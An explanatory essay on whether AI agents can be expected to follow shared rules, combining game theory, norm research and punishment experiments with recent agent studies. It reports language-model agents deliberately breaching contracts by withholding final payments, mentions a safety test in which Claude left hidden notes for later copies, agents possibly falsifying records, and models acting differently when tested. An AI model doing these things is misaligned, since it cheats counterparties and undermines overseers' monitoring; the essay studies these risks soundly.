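# Whether AI agents can be expected to follow shared rules, and how violations are detected

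## Shared rules, compliance and defection

People trade, negotiate and divide common resources on the assumption that most others will follow the same rules, which may be laws, contract terms, online platform policies or unwritten customs. Companies and private users now hand some of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. It is an open question whether these agents can also be expected to follow the rules.

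*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes ContractSim, an eleven-week simulation in which a company's AI agent arranges regular catering with a supplier's agent. The two agree on prices, delivery dates and a payment schedule, after which they can't send messages or renegotiate. In odd weeks the customer's agent decides how much to pay, and in even weeks the supplier's agent buys ingredients and delivers pizza, pasta and soup. The customer therefore pays in week 1 before receiving any food, relying on the supplier to deliver in week 2. Similarly, the supplier buys ingredients in week 10, relying on the customer to pay in week 11. Because the simulation ends after that payment is due, the customer loses nothing by withholding it.

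Three language models played both customer and supplier against a programmed partner that honoured the contract until the other side broke it. As the customer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the food had arrived. Its average score was 366, against 344 for a customer programmed to comply. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. In these games, the models were told only to maximise their own payoff. When Sajja and colleagues told them not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

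Agents have also made deals over real goods. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let copies of its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval. This is weak evidence of how agents acting for strangers would behave, because the employees were colleagues in one office and met to exchange the goods themselves.

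### Agents, principals and rules

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by using tools over many steps. Most agents today are built on language models. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the program plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. A program that only answers a prompt has no such loop, so it is not an agent.

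An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The agent has duties to its principal that are separate from any it has to the other party. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for their owners, covers several of these duties. An agent breaches loyalty if it agrees to terms worse than its principal would accept. It exceeds its authority if it closes a deal that the principal wanted to approve first, and breaches confidentiality if it reveals, for instance, that the principal faces a deadline.

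A shared rule is a standard of conduct that the members of a group ought to follow. The group here includes the parties an agent deals with on its principal's behalf. Shared rules can conflict with the agent's duties to its principal. For example, an agent that withholds the final payment to a caterer saves its principal money but breaks the contract, so a test that measures only loyalty could give it full marks.

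Who sets the shared rules depends on where the agents meet. Inside one company, management can impose them on every agent. Companies that deal with each other can write them into a contract or accept a platform's terms. On the open web, there may be no shared rules. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) gives the example of an agent that browses for the best price on materials and encounters a sales agent, a pricing bot or something malicious, with no way to verify who is behind it. Most companies have not deployed agents in such open settings. When Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, they found mainly internal assistants and narrowly limited customer-service agents.

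Compliance means acting as a shared rule requires. A violation is any act that breaks a shared rule, deliberate or not, and a defection is a violation that benefits the violator at the expense of those who comply. If a supplier's tomatoes spoil and too little soup arrives, the supplier has violated the contract without defecting. A customer who keeps the last payment it owes has defected. Sajja and colleagues use "defection" more loosely, for any breach. In a preliminary analysis, they had a language model help judge from the agents' written reasoning which breaches were deliberate. About 94% of the customers' breaches looked deliberate, compared with 56% of those by suppliers, who had to deal with spoilage and lost deliveries.

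A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a violator, such as a fine, exclusion or loss of reputation. The programmed supplier in ContractSim imposes one when it stops delivering to a customer who has not paid. It must first detect the missed payment, so it also acts as a monitor, which is a person, program or model that inspects behaviour and decides whether someone broke a rule.

### Rules with and without a temptation

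Some rules are in nobody's interest to break. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in a country picks the same side, and a driver who deviates risks getting hurt. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, classes such rules as conventions, along with languages and table manners. In game theory, conventions are solutions to coordination games, which have several Nash equilibria, or outcomes where no player gains by changing course alone. Once a convention is in place, expecting others to follow it is reason enough to follow it too.

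A boat that exceeds a fishing quota keeps all of the extra catch, while the damage to the stock falls on the whole fleet. Every captain would therefore like to exceed the quota while the others respect it. Bicchieri lists pollution and energy conservation as problems of the same kind. Tax evasion is similar, because evaders still use the services that other people pay for.

The standard model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two boats each choose once whether to keep to the quota, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is boat A's payoff, and the second is boat B's.

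| | B keeps to the quota | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting against a complier, the reward R = 3 for mutual compliance, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for complying alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because T > R > P > S. If B complies, A gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by complying. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by complying. Overfishing is better for A in both cases, and since B faces the same payoffs, both overfish and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual overfishing is the game's only Nash equilibrium. It also gives the lowest combined payoff, 2, compared with 5 when one boat defects and 6 when neither does.

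Talking beforehand does not help by itself. The captains can promise each other to respect the quota, but the payoffs from breaking the promise are still 5 and 1. Repeated dealings and the threat of punishment can give self-interested players a reason to comply, but a single encounter has neither.

### Why people comply anyway

People do follow rules of this kind, often with strangers and when a fine is unlikely. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of a 2006 book, Bicchieri argues that they are often playing a different game from the one in the table, because a norm has changed their preferences. A norm is a shared rule sustained by people's expectations of one another and their reactions to violations. Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for informal rules, not laws.

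On this account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to their situation, and prefer to follow it provided that they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people expect them to follow it, usually in the sense of thinking that they ought to. These expectations are enough for some people, but others comply only if they also believe that those who expect them to follow the rule may sanction them if they don't.

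The preference is conditional, so someone who stopped believing that others comply would no longer want to comply either. Bicchieri uses this to distinguish social norms from moral ones. A person who hasn't paid their dues can reasonably say that nobody else pays, but nobody accepts a soldier's excuse that others killed prisoners too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a narrowly selfish player most prefers to defect against a complier. A norm follower prefers mutual compliance, then mutual defection, then defecting against a complier, and last complying alone. If these outcomes are given the illustrative values 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, a norm follower who thinks the other side will comply with probability p can expect 3p from complying and 0.5p + (1 − p) from breaking the rule. Complying is better if p is above 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, the same person with the same preferences breaks the rule. The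 dilemma has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes, universal compliance and universal defection, and people's expectations determine which one occurs. Other values would give a different threshold, and Bicchieri assumes that people differ in how much compliance they need to see.

A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it, if the people who would comply under the right conditions no longer trust one another to do so. That distrust may be mistaken. *The Rules We Live By* cites a survey from the early 1970s in which all the Oregon landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. People may also overestimate compliance. Where they can hide their violations, a norm may have public support and seem widely followed long after many have stopped following it.

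According to Bicchieri, most compliance is automatic and set off by cues in the situation. She offers the definition as a reconstruction that yields testable predictions, not as a claim that people go through these steps in their heads. The main prediction is that behaviour should change when expectations do.

### Missed violations and false alarms

People's expectations of others rest partly on what they can observe. A monitor can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about someone who complied. Both errors can occur in ContractSim because only the supplier's agent sees its stock, the current prices and how much has spoiled, while the customer's agent sees what arrives. Bad luck and cheating can therefore look identical to the customer, and even the supplier programmed to comply ended up in breach in 2.8% of games.

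A small example quantifies the two errors, using the delivery losses from the simulation's most volatile setting. Suppose a customer orders eight soups, each of which takes one tomato. If the supplier orders twelve tomatoes, between six and twelve arrive, with each number equally likely. The contract therefore requires the supplier to order twelve and excuses any remaining shortfall. A defector orders only eight, saves the price of four, and receives between four and eight, again with each number equally likely. The customer never sees the tomatoes, so has to judge from the soup whether the supplier complied.

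| The customer raises the alarm if | Compliant suppliers flagged (false positive rate) | Defectors flagged (true positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 8 soups arrive | 29% | 80% |
| fewer than 7 soups arrive | 14% | 60% |
| fewer than 6 soups arrive | 0% | 40% |

The false positive rate is the share of compliant agents that a monitor wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of violators that it correctly flags, and the remainder are the missed violations. A strict customer catches four defectors in five and wrongly accuses more than a quarter of the honest suppliers. A lenient one accuses no honest supplier and lets three defectors in five go. No threshold avoids both errors, because honest and dishonest suppliers sometimes deliver the same number of soups. Better evidence would, such as the wholesaler's receipt for the tomatoes. (How many of the flagged suppliers are really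 defectors depends on a further number, the share of defectors among all suppliers.)

Whether a false alarm or a missed violation is worse depends on what the monitor's verdict leads to. The programmed customer in ContractSim permanently stops paying after the first breach it observes. With that kind of response, a false alarm would end a deal that was profitable for both sides. A missed violation lets the defector keep the gain and gives it a reason to defect again.

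Whether the customer is justified in expecting the supplier to order twelve tomatoes is a separate question from how the customer would find out that it had ordered eight, establish who is accountable, and respond. Either question can have a good answer without the other. Drivers have excellent grounds for expecting oncoming cars to keep to their side of the road even with no police in sight. A fisheries authority may have poor grounds for expecting restraint from any captain and still protect the stock, if inspectors catch most of the overfishing and the fines exceed the gain. With AI agents, the case for expecting compliance depends on whether anything in the software, or in the situation of its principal, has the effect that expectations and sanctions have among people. Detection depends on how much of an agent's conduct a monitor can see.

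## Why people can usually count on others to follow rules

Captains who share a fishing ground usually meet again next season, which gives even a selfish captain a reason to keep to the quota. Overfishing brings in a larger catch now, but other captains may then show less restraint in later years. Game theorists have worked out when the later loss outweighs the gain, both for partners who keep dealing with each other and for strangers. In experiments, many people comply, and pay to punish those who don't, even when they gain nothing by it.

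### Repeated dealings

Suppose the two boats play the quota game every season with the same payoffs as before (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1). Let δ (delta) be the weight a captain gives to next season's payoff compared with this season's. A captain who is fully patient but sees a 10% chance each season that the fishery will close for good has δ = 0.9. Each time one captain overfishes, the other finds out with probability q. If the other finds out, both overfish from then on. Otherwise they carry on as before.

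A captain who always complies gets R every season, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ) in total. A captain who overfishes once gets T now, and from next season on gets P every year with probability q, or R every year with probability 1 − q. Complying is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δ[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

The gain from one defection is T − R, and the loss in each season after cooperation ends is R − P. The same condition applies to a captain who plans to overfish every season until caught. In the quota game both differences equal 2, so q must be at least (1 − δ)/δ.

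| Weight on next season (δ) | Share of defections that must come to light (q) |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

If a captain values each round at 90% of the one before it (δ = 0.9), complying forever is worth 30 and defecting once is worth 32 − 18q, where q is the chance that the other captain discovers the defection. A chance of discovery of just 1/9 is therefore enough to remove the gain from defecting. At δ = 0.5, the other captain must catch every defection. If δ is below 0.5, even certain detection doesn't deter a selfish captain.

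The formula assumes that detection ends cooperation for good. If the captains resumed cooperating after a single bad season, no detection rate would be high enough to deter overfishing with these payoffs. The formula also assumes that nobody knows which season will be the last. In a known final season, the captains have no future cooperation to lose, so both overfish. They then have none to lose in the season before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season. Customers in ContractSim who kept the final payment also had no future cooperation to lose.

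A third assumption is that there are no false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports a compliant captain in 5% of seasons, and each report ends cooperation. At δ = 0.9, complying is then worth about 24 instead of 30, because a false report will probably end cooperation eventually. Captains then have less to lose by breaking the rules, so the detection rate needed to deter them rises from 11% to about 21%.

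Even when the condition holds, compliance is only one possible outcome. A captain who expects the other to overfish regardless has no reason to hold back, however much the future matters.

### Strangers

People also trade with others they may never meet again. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory of repeated games to people who change partners. In this setting, when someone defects against one member of a community, the other members punish them.

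In the simplest version, described by Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, every merchant knows how each new partner behaved in the previous round. Anyone who cheats gets cheated by the next honest merchant they meet, and then returns to good standing. A merchant who fails to punish a cheat is punished in the same way. If future trade matters enough, no merchant gains by breaking these rules, even if no two of them ever meet twice. But if merchants learn nothing about past conduct, and what a merchant does can never affect that merchant's later partners, even indirectly, they all cheat.

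Kandori showed that some communities can sustain cooperation without such news, even when people know only what happened to them personally. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the mechanism as contagion. A trader who has been cheated starts cheating everyone, their victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches whoever began it. Fear of this outcome keeps traders honest, but most of the people who suffer if it happens did nothing wrong. If traders meet a new partner every day, one cheater becomes two on the first day, up to four on the second and up to eight on the third. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori considers the arrangement brittle because a minor disturbance can bring down honest trade.

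In Kandori's other result, each person has a label that changes systematically with their conduct. If people can see a partner's label, even without knowing the partner's full history, a community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members.

### Merchant courts

A medieval merchant could sell poor cloth at a fair and be gone before the buyer noticed. The merchants' own judges had little power over someone who had left for a distant town. Milgrom and colleagues ask how their rulings could have had any effect, and build a model in which a judge does little more than maintain a label. Each trade has six steps:

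1. Before trading, a merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, each either honestly or not.
3. A merchant who was cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only after having made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge, who in the basic model never errs, awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment.
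6. The judge records any refusal.

Merchants deal honestly only with partners who made the enquiry and have no unpaid judgments. Everyone therefore has a selfish reason to make the enquiry and pay any judgment against them. A merchant who skips the enquiry gets cheated and can't complain, and one who refuses to pay a judgment loses all future trade.

The system works only if the penalty cancels the gain from cheating, the damages cover the victim's cost of complaining, and paying costs the cheat no more than losing a good name. In the most demanding example that Milgrom and colleagues give, an honest trade earns 1 and cheating an honest partner earns 7. An enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, a complaint costs 3, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. A penalty of 6 is then just enough, because it cancels the extra gain from cheating and the 3 that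 reach the victim cover the complaint. Each later trade earns two-thirds after the enquiry, and with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, all the later trades together are worth nine times that. A clean record is therefore also worth 6, so the cheat does no worse by paying the penalty than by refusing.

If everyone follows these strategies, nobody cheats, so nobody pays for complaints or penalties, and the only running cost is the enquiries. Milgrom and colleagues argue that keeping self-interested strangers honest always requires spending something on information, and that asking one judge whether a partner has unpaid judgments is probably cheaper than tracking down that partner's previous partners.

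The model drew on the fairs of Champagne, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* that public authorities, not private judges, enforced the contracts there. Records and boycotts could be enough under the model's assumptions, but the model is poor evidence that they were enough in Champagne.

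### Agreeing on what to punish

Milgrom and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what cheating is. Real buyers may disagree about whether a late delivery or a substitute product breaks a contract, and someone who boycotts a seller over a private grievance may boycott alone. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, build their model around this disagreement, with one seller and two buyers who each judge deliveries by their own standards.

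Suppose each buyer pays 10 in advance and a proper delivery costs the seller 6. The seller saves 6 by failing to deliver properly to one buyer. If that buyer then stays away for the next round, the seller loses a profit of 4, which is worth 3.6 at a discount factor of δ = 0.9. If both buyers stay away, the loss is 7.2. Only a joint boycott deters the seller, and each buyer has to decide separately whether to take part.

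The buyers can coordinate if an institution, such as a court, a guild or a village's elders, publicly classifies acts as wrongful or not. The institution needs no power to enforce anything. After a bad delivery, buyer A starts a boycott and announces which institution's classification it follows. Buyer B, who lost nothing, joins if the same classification covers enough of the wrongs that B fears. The seller now expects a joint boycott after any act that the institution classifies as wrongful, so it avoids such acts. Each buyer keeps joining later boycotts because staying out would suggest that the classification no longer suited it. The other buyer would then stop boycotting too, and both would lose their protection.

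Hadfield and Weingast derive several familiar features of law from these incentives. The classification has to be public and stable, or buyers couldn't predict what it would protect them from. It also has to be fairly general, because whoever makes the rules doesn't know every buyer's circumstances. But the rules don't have to be fair to everyone. If two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the rules need not protect a peasant who buys from the same seller.

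The model explains why people punish only if each buyer is indispensable to the boycott. In a market with a thousand buyers, one buyer's absence would barely weaken a boycott, so each could leave the punishing to others. Milgrom and colleagues address this by having merchants punish those who fail to punish. Hadfield and Weingast reject that solution as hard to justify and unworkable without an agreed classification.

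The economists Kaushik Basu (2000) and Robert Sugden (2004) argue that enforcement by police and courts also rests on people's expectations of one another. A fishing quota is enforced only if inspectors report violations, prosecutors bring charges, judges convict, and captains pay their fines. Each of them acts partly on what they expect the others to do. An inspector who thinks the court will throw out every case has little reason to board a boat. On this view, law enforcement is itself a convention, and if officials stopped expecting one another to apply a law, the state would no longer be enforcing it, even if it remained on the books.

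### What people do in experiments

The models above assume selfish players. To find out how people behave, economists often use public goods games. In the usual version, four players get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing one token costs the contributor 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. But a selfish player contributes nothing, whatever the others do, because keeping a token always pays that player more than contributing it.

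Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play this game only once, so nobody could be trying to build a reputation. Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating what they would contribute if the other three averaged 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. For one randomly chosen student in each group, the table counted instead of the first choice, so students had a reason to fill it in honestly.

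Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. About 30% contributed nothing, however much others gave. Another 14% matched others' contributions up to about half of the endowment, then gave less as others gave more. The remaining three students fitted none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators behave much like the norm followers in Bicchieri's account, whose willingness to comply depends on what they expect of others.

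Only four students matched the others exactly, however. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the average, which could explain why contributions fall when groups play the game repeatedly. Each player sees what the rest gave and contributes a little less, which lowers the average for the next round even if no one becomes more selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter later attributed the decline to this wish to contribute somewhat less than others in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009).

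Punishment can stop the decline. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they couldn't. In the rounds with punishment, students saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to assign points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10%. Assigning someone one point cost one token, and assigning ten cost 30. Some students stayed in the same group of four, while others were mostly among new people each round. Even in the fixed groups, the computer shuffled the order of the contributions shown, so nobody could track an individual from round to round.

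Selfish players would never punish in this game, since it costs them money and they can't gain a reputation for it. Without punishment, nobody would have a reason to contribute either. The students contributed the following average amounts out of 20 tokens.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
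| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Students mainly punished those who gave less than the rest of their group, and punished them more when the shortfall was larger. Students in fixed groups who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of their earnings for the round. When students in these groups received points after giving less than their full endowment, 89% of them contributed more in the next round.

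In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attributed the punishment to anger, after finding that free riding caused strong negative emotions among contributors. In 2002 they again found that cooperation flourished when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't, although punishers gained nothing materially. This willingness to punish without material gain fills the gap that Hadfield and Weingast's model leaves in large groups, because some people will punish even if their own contribution to deterrence is negligible.

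Punishment reduces the earnings of the person punished and uses up some of the punisher's tokens. In fixed groups, the gains from higher contributions outweighed these losses from round four onward. In groups whose members changed, they did so only in the last two rounds. Ten rounds may be too few to show the full benefit, but a group that met only briefly would have been better off without punishment.

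The other limit is that some people punish those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. Students in every city punished low contributors, but in some cities they were just as harsh on people who had given as much as they had or more. Such punishment was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in the least cooperative group of students to 90% in the most cooperative.

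Revenge is one likely reason students punished high contributors. Students who were punished in one round punished more high contributors in the next, perhaps because they assumed high contributors had punished them. The more common it was to punish high contributors in a city, the less effect punishment had on those who contributed too little. In five of the 16 cities, punished low contributors did not raise their contributions by a statistically significant amount. Herrmann and colleagues also found more punishment of high contributors in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

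People other than students also punish. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports on experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, all of which were willing to pay to punish unequal behaviour to some degree. A readiness to punish therefore seems widespread, but how much people punish varies widely between societies, and whom they punish also differs.

These experiments also made violations unusually easy to detect. In the rounds with punishment, everyone saw exactly what each group member had contributed, so a student might punish a generous member out of spite, but not by mistaking a generous contribution for a stingy one. Outside the laboratory, people have to find out who broke a rule before they can punish them.

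### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities get their members to follow rules. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares shared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries, some of which their users had managed successfully for centuries. Where these arrangements lasted, the people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to the users.

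The rules themselves often made monitoring easy. On some irrigation canals, farmers took water in turns. A farmer tempted to keep the gate open too long would usually find the next farmer already waiting beside it, so neither needed to hire a guard. Elsewhere, fines paid for enforcement. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of the fines.

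These communities used graduated sanctions, which started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of earlier ones. A first fine was often only a fraction of what the violator had gained. Ostrom's explanation for why such small fines worked is that most users were willing to comply as long as they believed that others did too. Violators who were fined learned that people had noticed, and everyone else was reassured that violations came to light. A selfish captain in the quota game, by contrast, would pay the fine and offend again. Users who kept offending faced heavier penalties and could eventually lose access to the resource.

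Mild first sanctions also limit the damage from mistakes. A farmer who takes extra water to save a crop in a drought, or whom a neighbour wrongly accuses, pays a small fine and stays in the community. Permanent exclusion after one report would deter more of the selfish users, but it would also drive out people who would have complied for decades. Case studies can't show how often such arrangements succeed. The users Ostrom describes also generally lived close together and expected their children to use the same land.

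### Conditions for compliance

The models, experiments and field studies suggest that six conditions help people count on others to follow rules. None of these conditions involves anything uniquely human, so we can also ask whether software agents meet them.

| Condition | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Lasting identity | A merchant with unpaid judgments returns under another name and trades as a newcomer. |
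| Something to lose | A captain about to retire gains from overfishing and doesn't suffer when cooperation ends. |
| Memory | A cheat's next partner knows nothing of the past and deals as if it had never happened. |
| Observable acts | Too few defections come to light to outweigh the gain, or false alarms hit those who comply. |
| Agreement on what counts as a violation | Each buyer boycotts over different wrongs, so the seller never faces a joint boycott. |
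| Enough people willing to sanction | Everyone knows who broke the rule and leaves the response to someone else. |

People sometimes follow rules even when most of these conditions are missing. Drivers keep to their side of the road because it is safer, and many students contributed in a game that they played only once and anonymously. The conditions matter most when people can gain by breaking the rule, and one condition can sometimes make up for the lack of another. Captains who expect to fish for decades need less watching than those who may leave next year, and merchants who never meet twice can rely on a judge's records instead of their own memories. Those records are of little use, however, if a merchant can escape a bad reputation without losing anything.

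## Which conditions for compliance software agents meet

Lasting identity is the condition that software agents most clearly fail. An operator whose agent has a bad reputation can shut it down and start an identical copy under a new name within seconds. Agents could meet some of the other conditions better than people do, because developers can test them before use, log everything they do and train them to comply.

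### New names

States partly create people's identities. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces legal surnames to the Qin dynasty, which imposed them in the fourth century BC to make its subjects easier to tax. Companies have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. AI agents have no equivalent, and it isn't obvious what a registered name would refer to, because an agent combines a model, instructions, stored notes and accounts, any of which its operator can replace. If the operator changes the model but keeps the account, the account's reputation will still be based on the old model's behavior.

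Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the same problem among people on early internet forums and auction sites. They argue that no penalty can be worse for an offender than starting again under a new name, since anyone who faces a harsher one will drop the old name. If a community treats newcomers as well as established members, offenders lose nothing by starting again, so the community can deter cheating only by treating newcomers worse.

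In their model, players meet a random partner each round. Both get 1 if both comply and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Everyone can look up the history of every name, and new names are free. After each round, new players replace a fixed share of the existing ones. In their first round, newcomers comply when they meet an established player, who sometimes cheats them without losing a good reputation.

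Suppose 10% of players leave each round, and established players cheat newcomers with probability d. An established player who cheats another established player gains 1 but has to return as a newcomer. Nine in ten of a newcomer's partners are established, and the newcomer loses 2 when a partner cheats, so the average loss is 1.8d. The returning player also forgoes the extra 1 from cheating newcomers, which averages another 0.1d. The player has a 90% chance of still being in the game, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 1.9d. This is greater than the gain of 1 if d is above about 58%.

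Honest newcomers get cheated too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Players earn about 5% less on average than they would if everyone complied, and about 11% less if 20% leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. If more than about 38% leave each round, even cheating every newcomer is not enough to deter cheating. Turnover would be that high in a market where operators set up agents for one or two deals and then disappeared.

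An entry fee could replace the dues, but it would exclude some players and fail to deter others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If 10% of players leave each round, the fee must exceed 111 to stop a rich player from cheating and registering again, but a poor player can expect to gain only 10 from their whole time in the game.

Their preferred solution is an intermediary that certifies only one name per person in each community. A cryptographic technique lets the intermediary sign the name without seeing it, so people stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by taking a new name. For software agents, the intermediary would have to limit names per principal, because an operator could get around a per-agent limit by creating another agent.

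### Something to lose

Even an agent that keeps its name may lose little by breaking a rule. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, list what deters a human official from breaking the law: prison, a damaged reputation, the unpleasantness of litigation, and personal morality. By default, none of these deters an agent that merely does what its principal wants. Such an agent also owns nothing a court could seize.

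An agent's principal has money and a reputation, so fining the principal may work. But a captain who overfishes both makes the decision and pays the fine, whereas an agent's principal may have given it only a general instruction. Hadfield and Koh give the example of telling an agent to go and make $1 million. The principal hasn't chosen the individual acts and may be unable to foresee or prevent them. Fines should therefore be more reliable at deterring violations that a principal orders than violations that an agent arrives at by itself.

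### Memory and records

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the software around it stores notes and supplies them again. Without notes, an agent treats someone who cheated it in an earlier session as a stranger, and a past penalty doesn't make it more careful.

Operators can fix this with a database, which can be better than human memory because a thousand copies of an agent can consult one record of every deal any of them has made. In Milgrom and colleagues' model, merchants had to buy this kind of information from a judge.

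Records only help if the people or agents they describe can't alter them. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records, and cite a model by Pei (2025) of communities whose members can manipulate theirs. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, though it can sometimes survive among players who stay for a moderate time. Without manipulation, cooperation is generally easier to sustain when players expect to stay longer. Hadfield and Koh also mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating the loss of its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

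### Observation, agreement and sanctions

Software can record every message an agent sends and every tool it uses. In ContractSim, a log of the supplier's orders would have shown whether too little soup arrived because of spoilage or because the supplier ordered too few tomatoes. But the log normally belongs to the operator, who may not want to show it to the other side.

Developers can also test an agent in thousands of simulated deals before it handles a real one, which no employer could do with a job applicant. The results apply to every copy that runs the same version with the same instructions and tools. But a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real deals, which would make the results a poor guide.

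Agents also need to agree with people, and with one another, on what counts as a violation. Language models can read laws as written, so programmers don't have to translate each law into code, as older legal scholarship assumed they would. The models have also improved quickly. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned at most a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's later model o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. When judging negligence, both people and language models give more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. This suggests that agents and people will often classify the same acts as violations, though they still need an authority to settle cases that the rules don't cover.

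The remaining condition is that enough agents are willing to punish. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish free riders because free riding made them angry. A software agent punishes only if its training or instructions lead it to, and models differ in how much they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a donation game by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher for it, while agents running Google's Gemini punished so much that they lost resources.

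Agents that never punish rule-breakers could weaken compliance among people too. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, people follow many rules partly because others refuse to deal with violators. If AI agents take over the buying and always choose the cheapest offer, human sellers lose some of their reason to comply.

### Many copies of one model

When a hundred people handle contracts, their mistakes are largely independent. Suppose each has a 2% chance of misreading a particular clause. On average, two misread it, and the chance that more than ten do is below one in 100,000. If a hundred copies of one agent handle the contracts instead, and the copies always err together, the average is still two, but there is a 2% chance that all hundred break the same rule at once.

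Hadfield and Koh expect such correlated errors to make the economy more fragile. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse. Norms are similarly fragile, because people who comply only while most others do will keep complying despite a few violators, but not if half the market suddenly breaks the rule. A monitor that runs the same model may misread the clause the same way and miss the violation. But once the developer finds the error, a single correction fixes every copy.

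### Programs that read each other's code

People can promise to comply if the other side does, but they can't inspect each other's intentions. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) analyzed games played by programs that can read one another. In the quota game, each captain would write a program that decides whether to overfish, and a computer would run both. Both captains could submit the same program, which keeps to the quota if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise overfishes.

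The texts match, so both boats comply and get 3. A captain who submits anything else faces a boat that overfishes, and gets at most 1. Neither captain gains by switching, so the two programs are a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, called a program equilibrium. It sustains compliance in a single encounter, without reputation, memory or later punishment.

The same method can sustain unfair outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any combination of strategies that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the quota game, that minimum is 1. Two captains could therefore also be in equilibrium with a program that has boat A always comply and boat B comply 40% of the time, which would give A 1.2 on average and B 4.2.

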